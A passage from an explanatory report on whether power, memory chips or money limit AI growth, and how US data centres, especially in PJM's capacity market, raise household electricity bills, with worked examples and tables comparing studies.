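A grid connection is different because American grid operators don't sell places in the queue to the highest bidder, so a developer who would gain billions from an early connection can't outbid one who would gain almost nothing. Some operators now let certain projects go first, but they choose them with a scoring system. Works in Progress proposes a fast track in which operators would study small groups of projects throughout the year and auction the places. AI companies could then pay to shorten their own wait, though not necessarily anyone else's.

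Bidding also can't quickly increase the supply of something that takes years to make. If ten companies each want a turbine this year and the factories can make only five, any one company could get a turbine by outbidding others, but five would still go without. Higher prices do eventually lead manufacturers to expand, though they have done so cautiously.

The two sides are therefore partly talking about different periods. Buyers who can pay almost any price will probably get their power over five or ten years, but some of them will wait over one or two. The waiting hasn't prevented very fast growth so far. In 2025, the year McGeady and colleagues called electricity the binding limit, OpenAI more than tripled its power capacity and the world's stock of AI computing tripled. That stock might have grown faster with more power, but only if there had been enough chips.

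### Memory and chip production

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits next to the processor in the same package. A shortage of this memory therefore limits the number of finished AI chips, however many processors TSMC makes. By November 2025, SK Hynix, a leading South Korean supplier, had sold all it could make through 2026, according to *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025). The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 and lists chip packaging among the other bottlenecks.

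This is hard to explain if power alone is holding AI back. Companies with large stocks of idle chips would order fewer, and memory makers would have some output to spare. This isn't proof, because buyers place orders up to two years ahead and may order more than they need to keep their place in line, as turbine buyers do. Both shortages can also exist at once. More power would help a company run the chips it has in stock, but it couldn't increase the number delivered next year.

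The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rental price covers the building and electricity as well as the chip, so the increase shows that working computing capacity is scarce but not which of the three is in short supply.

For the longer term, EPRI assumes that chip production can support 70% more AI power capacity each year. At that rate, capacity couldn't keep doubling every year, even with unlimited electricity. But chip production would still grow much faster than the data-centre construction the IEA expects, so power would become the limit well before 2030, unless money ran out first.

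Researchers at Epoch AI have given the power constraint different weight over the years. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, predicted that power would be the first limit to bind, followed by chip manufacturing. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* similarly reports that companies would probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030. The December 2025 article plays down the power problem.

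Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* argues that an American national project bringing the country's computing resources under one organisation could, by the end of 2027, complete a training run that the existing trend would reach only around 2030. For a while, chips would limit the project more than power. A government could concentrate existing chips and electricity on one purpose much faster than industry can produce more of either, so we can infer little from this case about companies competing with each other.

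### Money

America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Worldwide spending on AI data centres will be almost $1 trillion. At $33 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 30 GW, which is enough to double the AI capacity in place at the end of 2025. Doubling it again in 2027 would take another 60 GW and $2 trillion, and a third doubling would take $4 trillion, unless data centres became cheaper per gigawatt.

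Spending has been growing by about 70% a year and already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, so more of the money now has to come from lenders and shareholders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The full amount would pay for less than 2.5 GW.

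Whether investors keep paying depends on revenue. Dwarkesh pointed out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* in 2025 that the United States was spending about $400 billion a year on AI, so the data centres then under construction had to earn at least that much over their lifetimes. OpenAI and Anthropic together expected revenue of only $20 billion that year. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Even so, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic went public amid growing fears of an AI bubble, and that the bond market is likely to rate its debt as junk.

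Money probably isn't the binding limit for the leading companies for now, since an extra $10 billion wouldn't get them memory that SK Hynix has promised to someone else. But it could become the limit faster than anything else, because investors can change their minds in a week, while power plants and chip factories take years to build.

The leading developers have also been able to grow faster than total supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, so they still had room to expand this way. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects this room to run out within a few years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need worldwide spending to more than double every year, which is possible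 only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

### Different limits in different places

According to IEEE ComSoc, American companies have the best chips but limited power to run them, while China has plenty of power but American export controls restrict its purchases of advanced chips. *AI's bottleneck is power* (ruima, 2025) includes a translated Chinese analysis that also contrasts America's lack of power with China's difficulty in turning electricity into computing. Another gigawatt of power would therefore add little to China's AI capacity today, while another million advanced chips would add a lot.

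In the United States, power affects where companies build more than whether they build. CSIS expects Northern Virginia to reach at least 20 GW by 2030 despite the long waits, because some services need to be near its fibre networks. Training can happen elsewhere, and 29 states are on course to more than double their data-centre capacity. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin likewise describes the shortage as a set of local bottlenecks rather than a worldwide lack of electricity. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity was idle for half of 2024, although the state's grid operator forecasts a shortage for the summer of 2028.

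Companies in the same country can also face different limits. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic had more work than its computers could do. SpaceXAI had chips and power that were apparently worth more to a competitor than to itself, so something else must have limited it, probably demand for its models.

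Sometimes the limit is a company's own decision rather than a physical constraint. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, a delay that more electricity would not have shortened.

### Whether less compute means less capable AI

The argument about power usually assumes that AI can't improve much without more compute. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave reasons to doubt this in December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that much of AI's recent improvement had come from better algorithms, not only from more compute. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute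 Anthropic uses for training. But McCandlish also called compute an important foundation for AI research and development.

A better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one quantity:

**effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress in language models found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, had halved about every eight months since 2012. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year. If compute for the largest training runs also grows fourfold a year, the two gains together raise effective compute about 11-fold a year.

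If a developer can't get any more power, its compute grows only as fast as chips become more efficient, or 1.4 times a year. If algorithms keep improving as fast as before, effective compute still grows about fourfold a year. Capability seems to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the developer would progress at a little under 60% of its former pace. After three years it would be about 1.3 years behind where it would otherwise have been.

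Some recent gains in model capability don't show up in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by this loss and by their score on an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly better loss of 0.876 and scored 137. o1's higher score came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results.

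This comparison understates how much compute the progress took. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, and reasoning models such as o1 do much more calculation for each answer. Some of the demand for electricity therefore moved from pretraining to later training and inference. Pretraining has also started to improve again. TheZvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and has fallen a lot since.

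Anthropic may also be unusual. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. However, the company has acted on its view of compute. It used to support regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ FLOP, but since June 2026 it has recommended starting at 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models.

### Why researchers still need compute

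Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites. A 40 MW training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about 3% of that. Yet in April 2026 the company signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, and then rented Colossus 1. It evidently needs most of its computing for customers and experiments, so the size of its training runs is a poor guide to how much power it could use.

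Experiments are also where better algorithms come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

**rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. If AI multiplied labour by ten, progress would speed up about 3.5 times with the same research compute, or tenfold if research compute also grew tenfold. These estimates depend on exponents from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and nobody knows their true values. But extra labour does help less without extra compute, because researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work.

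The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.3 to 3 times), and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether compute was close to becoming a limit.

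METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli argues the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing as well. If so, a company that couldn't get more power would have gained much less from the same AI researchers. In that case, my example of a developer with constant power is too optimistic, because it assumes algorithms would keep improving at the old rate.

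Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than the American leaders but are only about six to seven months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. One reason the gap is so small is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so losing a large share of compute causes a fairly short delay. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a developer that loses half its compute falls behind by only three or four months. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the Americans' models and methods. If a lack of power slowed the American leaders, they would have no developers ahead of them to learn from.

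A limit on compute restricts how much work AI can do more directly than it restricts how capable the best model is. A company can train an excellent model with 3% of its computers and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it.

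## How data centres change what households pay for electricity

Data centres have raised household electricity bills most in the area served by the grid operator PJM, where 67 million people live. Many homes there pay $10 to $30 a month more than in early 2025 to keep power plants available, and the market's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the total cost to data centres. Nationwide studies find much smaller effects on households, partly because most of their data come from before PJM's prices jumped.

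A new data centre can raise a household's bill by increasing the wholesale price of electricity, the payments that keep power plants available for peak demand, or the cost of lines and substations. It can also lower the bill if it pays more towards the grid than it adds to the grid's costs.

### Wholesale prices

Power plants sell electricity in wholesale markets. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price that every plant receives.

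Suppose customers need 900 MW, and the most expensive plant required to supply it charges $40 per MWh. A data centre then adds 50 MW of demand, which requires a plant that charges $44. All the plants now receive $44, so total payments rise from $36,000 to $41,800 an hour. The data centre pays $2,200 of the extra $5,800, and the other customers pay the remaining $3,600 for the same electricity as before. That $3,600 goes to plants whose costs haven't changed.

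Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), economists at the Dallas Fed and the University of California, Davis, estimated the size of this effect in *Processing Power*. They modelled 23 American regional markets that trade over lines of limited capacity. For each hour, the model meets demand with the cheapest available plants, once with data centres and once without. They estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. Trade also spread the increase to regions with few data centres. About half of the extra money went to plants whose costs hadn't risen.

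Bills rise by a smaller percentage than energy prices because energy makes up roughly half of a typical retail price, according to an estimate by Dallas Fed researchers reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can't avoid is quietly surging*. If suppliers passed on the whole increase, a 6.9% rise in energy prices would add about 3.5% to the average bill, and a 15% rise in northern Virginia would add about 7.5% to bills there.

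These figures come from an October 2026 revision, and some news articles still quote the March draft. In that draft, Kay and colleagues put the national effect so far at 2–6% and expected 20–50% by 2028. They now estimate a larger effect so far but expect only 12.3% by 2028. One difference is that the March model held the flow of power between regions fixed, while the new one lets regions trade. In both versions, they had to guess how hard data centres run, because nobody publishes their hourly use and about a third of the sites in the data don't report their capacity.

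### Capacity prices in PJM

A capacity market pays power plants to be available at peak demand, separately from the energy they sell. PJM buys capacity for a "delivery year" that runs from June to May:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of that year and adds a reserve.
2. It draws a curve that sets how much it will pay for each possible amount of capacity. The price rises steeply when supply falls short of the target.
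3. Plant owners offer their capacity at the lowest price they would accept.
4. The point where the offers meet the curve sets a single price, in dollars per megawatt per day, and every accepted plant receives it.
5. The companies that supply households pay for their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on.

New Jersey's utility regulator investigated this market in 2026. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, report how much data centres added to the cost of three auctions, according to the market monitor, which reran each auction without them. For 2026/27, for example, they raised the cost by 82.1%, which means that they caused 82.1 ÷ 182.1, or 45%, of the final total. Utility Dive gives the monitor's estimate for a fourth auction, held in July 2026:

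| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Data centres therefore account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion that PJM's last four auctions cost, or 46%.

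Data centres had this effect although they hardly changed the amount of capacity PJM bought, increasing it by only 0.7% in the 2026/27 auction. Supply was so tight that a small increase in demand raised the price a lot, and PJM had to pay that price for every megawatt it bought.

Price caps that PJM introduced from the 2026/27 auction make the data centres' share appear to fall over time. The cap holds down the actual price, while the monitor's price without data centres was already below it. Without a cap, data centres would have raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by 278% instead of 82%, and caused 74% of the total. The cap has saved customers a lot of money. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, by Phillips, reports that in PJM's own simulation, the price for 2028/29 would have been $554.72 without the cap and the auction would have cost $29.7 billion.

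For a household that adds 2 kW to peak demand, the first jump works out like this:

1. At $28.92 per MW-day, 2 kW (0.002 MW) costs 5.8 cents a day, or $21 a year.
2. At $269.92, it costs 54 cents a day, or $197 a year.
3. The household pays **$176 a year** more.

If data centres caused 64% of the new cost, about $125 of the $197 is due to them.

The average home in PJM's area uses more than 2 kW at the peak. *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households* (Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey, 2026) starts from an average of 880 kWh a month and assumes that average use is 40% of peak use. That implies about 3 kW at the peak and a capacity cost of $30 a month at the 2026/27 price. The first jump in the capacity price alone would add $22 a month for such a home. In New Jersey, bills rose by between $22.67 and $28.02 a month in June 2025, and the state's regulator called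 capacity prices the main driver, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant*.

Customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices (PJM, 2026). A utility that owns enough plants receives about as much from the auction as it pays. Other suppliers buy part of their power years ahead, so a jump in the auction price reaches their customers gradually. Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, estimates that customers there pay an extra $10 to $20 or more a month in capacity charges.

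### Forecasts and market rules

Some analysts think PJM's own forecasts and rules caused much of the increase. Mahesh and colleagues, who work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, point out that PJM's price depends on how much demand it expects, so a wrong forecast costs customers money immediately. For 2025/26, the monitor found that removing all data centres from the forecast would have saved $9.33 billion. Removing only those that weren't running yet would have saved $7.74 billion, or 83% of that amount.

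PJM's forecasts have also been too high. It cut its data-centre forecast by 800 MW in 2024 and by 1,100 MW in 2025. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the utility Exelon cut its forecast of highly probable data centres by 11,000 MW in summer 2026, about the peak demand of all Maryland.

SemiAnalysis later rebuilt PJM's reliability model and found that PJM also underestimates supply. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 GW. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have made their plants more resistant to winter weather, but PJM's method doesn't fully account for either. Boswall and colleagues calculate that the error cost ratepayers $6.7 billion in 2025/26 and $4.9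 billion the next year. They also criticise PJM for paying existing plants the same high price that is meant to attract new ones. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and upgrades provided only 525 of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought.

These estimates can't be added to the monitor's, because each calculation changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was. For 2025/26, the estimated costs of data centres ($9.3 billion) and the modelling error ($6.7 billion) together exceed the auction's entire cost of $14.7 billion. Supply was so tight that either fewer data centres or a few more gigawatts of power plants would have brought the price down sharply.

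Texas is the main comparison for PJM's area because it has attracted about as much AI construction but has no capacity market. Its plants earn money only when they sell electricity, at prices that can reach $5,000 per MWh in a shortage. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has forecast up to 77.9 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, but the forecast doesn't set any price, and traders largely ignored it. Mahesh and colleagues report that Texas prices have been roughly stable for three years. Over a year, the price of contracts for future electricity rose 11–17% in Texas and 12–20% in PJM's area, so the two regions differ mostly in the capacity charge.

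Even so, the Cornell study discussed below estimates that data centres raised wholesale prices around Dallas–Fort Worth by almost 17% in 2025. Prices can stay stable and still be higher than they would have been without data centres, especially in a state that, like Texas, added large amounts of solar power and batteries.

In 2025, the summer price in the capacity auction run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, rose from $30 to $666.50 per MW-day after MISO introduced a new demand curve. Most households there had little exposure to the increase because their utilities own power plants. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) likewise argues that if data centres inherently raised household costs, similar data-centre growth would raise prices by similar amounts everywhere.

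The comparisons show that market rules determine how much a given amount of growth costs. Data centres were still partly responsible, because without them PJM would have had enough spare capacity to avoid most of the jump. The monitor combines the two explanations. In November 2026 it found that the last four auctions weren't competitive, mainly because PJM had included forecast data-centre demand.

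The next auction, which runs from 9 to 15 December, is now also in dispute. Consumer advocates from five states have asked the federal regulator, FERC, to postpone it, and the monitor warns that the auction could add another $5–10 billion in data-centre costs. PJM's board refused to postpone it, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the price cap will keep costs from rising above their present level.

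### Lines and substations

Utilities recover the cost of lines and substations through regulated rates. A regulator adds up the value of the utility's equipment, allows a percentage return on it, and adds running costs. It then divides the total among households, businesses and industry, a step called cost allocation.

A data centre usually pays for its own connection, such as a dedicated substation. But its demand may also require a larger transmission line a hundred kilometres away, which utilities often classify as an improvement for everyone. Customers in 7 of the 13 PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centres, according to an analysis cited in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review funded by Google's charity.

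The most detailed estimate of who pays comes from a Cornell University study that Fengqi You and his colleagues published in *Nature Energy* on 9 November 2026. They examined spending on four major American grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and planned data centres, and compared the costs each group of customers caused with what it was charged. According to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion.

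The formulas that You blames divide the cost of new equipment according to past electricity use. A data centre that hasn't opened yet has no past use, so existing customers pay for the expansion it needs.

CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* gives more of the study's numbers, and they show that data centres are only part of the reason households pay too much:

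| 2025 | Costs caused | Costs charged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $8.25 billion | $3.1 billion | −$5.1 billion |
| Households | about $3.5 billion | about $16 billion | +$12.5 billion |
| Everyone else | about $22.5 billion | about $15 billion | −$7.4 billion |
| Total | $34.2 billion | $34.2 billion | 0 |

The row for everyone else is the total minus the figures for data centres and households. If households covered everything that others failed to pay, data centres account for about 40% of what households overpaid, and other businesses and industry account for the rest.

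CBS News and Kantra report the study's finding about rural households differently. CBS News reports that rural residents in some cases faced cost increases 76% larger than urban ones. According to Kantra, the share of households spending more than 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more in rural areas than in cities. Kantra's version is more specific and seems more likely to be accurate. It doesn't show that rural bills rose 76% more, because many households could cross the 6% threshold after a small increase if they were already close to it.

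Residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. Maryland's consumer advocate has complained to FERC that PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion of transmission costs caused by data centres that are mostly in other states. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to customers' bills over ten years.

### When new demand lowers bills

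A new customer who shares the fixed costs of plants and lines can make electricity cheaper for everyone else.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 million MWh, so its average price is $100 per MWh. A data centre then buys 2 million MWh. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's costs, the average price falls to $1.1 billion ÷ 12 million, or about $92. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about $108. The dividing line is $200 million, at which the new electricity costs exactly the old average of $100 per MWh:

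**the average price falls if the cost of serving new demand, per MWh, is below the current average price**

This assumes that all customers pay the same price. If the data centre gets a discount, other customers can end up paying more even when the average price falls.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) found that prices have tended to fall in states where demand grew and have risen where it shrank. Having many data centres didn't seem to change this pattern. Most new grid spending from 2019 to 2024 replaced old equipment, which utilities would have done anyway, so growing states could spread that cost over more sales. The researchers warn that the past may be a poor guide to the future, and point to PJM as the example.

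EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) looked at 2015 to 2024 and reached a similar result. The main power system costs per unit of electricity fell as demand grew, and EPRI found no evidence that data centres had shifted costs onto households.

A correlation across states can't prove that growth lowered prices, since cheap electricity also attracts companies. But there is direct evidence for individual utilities. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study which found that a typical 100 MW data centre paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. The study estimated that each gigawatt of data centres could lower household bills by 1–2% at the Californian utility PG&E. PG&E uses only about 45% of its grid's capacity on average, so it has more room for new customers than utilities in northern Virginia. The saving also depends on making data centres pay up front for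 the upgrades they need.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the studies are lined up by period, region and type of price:

| Study | Period and region | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle | since 2019, US states | retail prices | growth went with lower prices |
| EPRI | 2015–2024, US states | retail prices and utility costs | no cost shift to households |
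| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 2020–2025, 42 utilities | household prices | up 0.17 cents per kWh |
| Kay and colleagues | up to 2025, whole US | wholesale prices | up 6.9% |
| Cornell | 2020–2025, four grids | who pays for new equipment | data centres paid 38% |
| PJM's monitor | 2025–2029, PJM's area | capacity costs | 46% due to data centres |

For the Harvard and University of Pennsylvania study, a working paper, Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine compared prices at utilities serving 385 data centres with an estimate of what prices would have been without the new sites. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports that data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4% of the total increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh, about 15% of the increase. A home that uses 880 kWh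 a month would pay about $1.50 more each month.

The largest disagreement between the studies comes from the years they cover. PJM's first expensive capacity year began in June 2025, so studies that end in 2024 miss it, and a study of 2020 to 2025 includes only seven months of it. Under Mahesh and colleagues' assumption about peak use, a capacity price of $269.92 per MW-day equals 2.8 cents per kWh. If data centres caused 64% of that, they added 1.8 cents per kWh, about ten times the average effect that Rana and colleagues found.

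Location matters almost as much. A national average combines Virginia and New Jersey with states that have plenty of spare capacity. The Cornell researchers found no clear increase in wholesale prices in New York and New England, which have few data centres, but found increases of 15% in Virginia and 20% in California's southern Bay Area. Kay and colleagues found a 15.0% increase in Virginia using a different model, so the wholesale effect there is fairly well established.

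The studies also measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Virginia's legislative auditor found that the state's rates "appropriately allocate costs" to the customers responsible for them, including data centres, as AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* points out. The auditor looked only at Virginia's rates over earlier years. In the Cornell study, You and colleagues counted new spending in 2025, including costs that reached customers in other states.

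No result in the table shows the full effect on a household, because each covers only some of the costs or some of the years. A household in New Jersey may pay more through all three routes at once, while one in a state with spare capacity in its power plants and lines may save money.

### Fuel, storms and old equipment

Electricity prices would have risen even without AI. Household rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026), but most of that was general inflation. Adjusted for inflation, the average price for all customers was 3% higher than in 2019, and almost all of that increase came in 2025. Real prices fell in 23 states.

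Where bills rose most, data centres were often not the main reason. Rivera Rivota and colleagues give several examples:

- In California, spending on wildfires adds roughly 4 cents per kWh, and payments to owners of rooftop solar panels add up to 2.5 cents for customers without them.
- In Florida, repairs after the 2024 hurricanes added 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kWh to household prices.
- In Maine, repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost the average customer of the largest utility about $20 a month.

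Each of these costs is comparable to or larger than the 1.8 cents that data centres added through PJM's first expensive auction.

Gas prices cause much of the year-to-year change in electricity prices, because gas plants generate 43% of American electricity and often set the wholesale price. Old equipment raises costs more steadily. About 70% of power transformers and transmission lines are at least 25 years old, and yearly investment in local distribution grids grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023.

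These causes are partly linked to data centres. When a data centre makes a gas plant run more often, bills become more sensitive to the gas price. Data centres also compete with utilities for transformers.

### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Researchers agree that data centres will raise prices further, but published forecasts range from 6% to 60%. Much of that range comes from comparing different things:

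| Forecast | Price and region | Year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | wholesale, US | 2028 | 12.3% |
| Johnson and colleagues | power costs, US | 2030 | 6–29% |
| Johnson and colleagues | wholesale, worst regions | 2030 | up to 57% |
| Earlier research | household bills, US | 2030 | about 8% |
| Earlier research | household bills, worst areas | 2030 | over 25% |
| ICF | household rates, PJM's area | 2030 | 30–60% |

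Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University led the study with the widest range. AlphaGalileo's *New Study Looks at the Impact of Data Centers on Power Bills* gives its national figures, which also include cryptocurrency mining. The headline figure of 57% refers to wholesale costs. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* states this in its text but also calls the figure a rise in bills.

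If energy makes up half of the retail price, a 6–29% rise in wholesale prices adds about 3–15% to bills, and a 57% rise adds about 28%. These results are consistent with the earlier estimates reported by ConsumerAffairs, about 8% on average and over 25% in some areas, so the forecasts agree more closely than the headlines suggest.

The forecast by the consulting firm ICF, quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*, is higher mainly because it covers PJM's area and the whole household rate. That rate also includes the cost of new lines, ageing equipment and fuel, so not all of the 30–60% is due to data centres.

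Data centres have a small effect on the general cost of living. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that they will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030. Households for whom electricity is already a large expense will notice the increase much more. About 24% of American households couldn't pay an electricity bill in full at some point in 2024.

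All these forecasts depend on how many data centres companies build. Fewer data centres would mean lower wholesale prices, but could leave households paying for equipment that utilities built for sites that never opened.

### Making data centres pay

State regulators are increasingly putting data centres in their own customer class, with a special tariff. Oregon has passed a law that requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries. Delaware has paused new connections above 25 MW while it develops a tariff, and Ohio has been preparing one too.

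A minimum payment is an important part of many such tariffs. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. AI boom is completely upending the electricity market* describes why utilities want one. A company planned to open a large data centre in Virginia in 2013 but delayed it by four years, after regulators had already approved $42 million of grid upgrades for it. Much of this equipment was unused during the delay, which cost nearby customers millions of dollars.

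Suppose a utility spends $100 million on equipment for a 200 MW data centre and expects to recover the money through charges on the power the centre uses. If the centre uses only 50 MW, the company that runs it pays $25 million and other customers cover the remaining $75 million. If the tariff requires the company to pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved, it pays $80 million and the others cover $20 million. Regulators can also ask for collateral, so that the money is available if the company goes bankrupt.

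These tariffs are too new for anyone to have measured their effect well, but Rana and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found no clear price increase from data centres owned by the largest technology companies, but did find one from sites that rent space to other businesses. Household prices also rose less where the utility had experience with large industrial customers. Better contracts could explain both results, though the largest companies may have chosen places with more spare capacity.

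A tariff protects households less if the utility can avoid it by signing a separate contract with a data centre. Many data centres have confidential contracts, often at discounted rates. Consumer advocates usually can't see these contracts, so they can't check whether the data centre covers the cost of supplying it.

Even a well-designed tariff can't protect other customers from a higher capacity price. Suppose existing customers need 95 MW and pay $100 per MW-day. A data centre that needs 5 MW arrives, and the price rises to $300. The data centre pays for all of its own capacity, which costs $1,500 a day. But the existing customers' cost rises from $9,500 to $28,500 a day, and the tariff doesn't charge the data centre for the extra $19,000.

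In the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, made at the White House on 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres need. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, says that companies can't fulfil the pledge under PJM's present rules, because their demand raises the price for everyone in the same auction. He proposes that data centres contract for their own power plants, and that PJM hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that can't. Other customers would then pay a price that doesn't depend on data centres. According to Canary Media, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon has opposed requiring data centres to bring their own capacity and prefers rules that only encourage it.

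PJM is planning a smaller version of this idea, a one-time purchase of new capacity to cover its shortfall. Its original plan would have spread the cost over all customers in each area. In September 2026 FERC suspended that plan for five months and said that dividing the cost this way might be unjust. PJM now proposes to divide the cost according to how much demand from large users grows in each area, and to start buying in March 2027.

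At the maximum price, the purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years, before subtracting what the new plants earn in PJM's regular auctions. Boswall and colleagues object that no data centre has committed to paying. Each state still has to decide how to pass the cost on to large users, and data centres that arrange their own supply can opt out. If too few remain, households could be paying for the new plants until 2043.

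## Shortages, pollution and public opposition

The grid operator PJM has arranged about 4% less dependable capacity for 2028/29 than its reliability standard requires. The gap raises the risk of outages, although lower demand forecasts may close most of it. Data centres have also begun to disturb the grid themselves. In July 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected almost at once after a single power line failed. Other harms fall on people who live near particular sites. Local opposition has stopped some projects but has not yet stopped the industry's growth.

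### What a reserve margin is

A grid operator needs more capacity than its forecast of peak demand, because some plants will break down and the weather may be worse than expected. The extra is the reserve margin:

**reserve margin = (installed capacity ÷ forecast peak demand) − 1**

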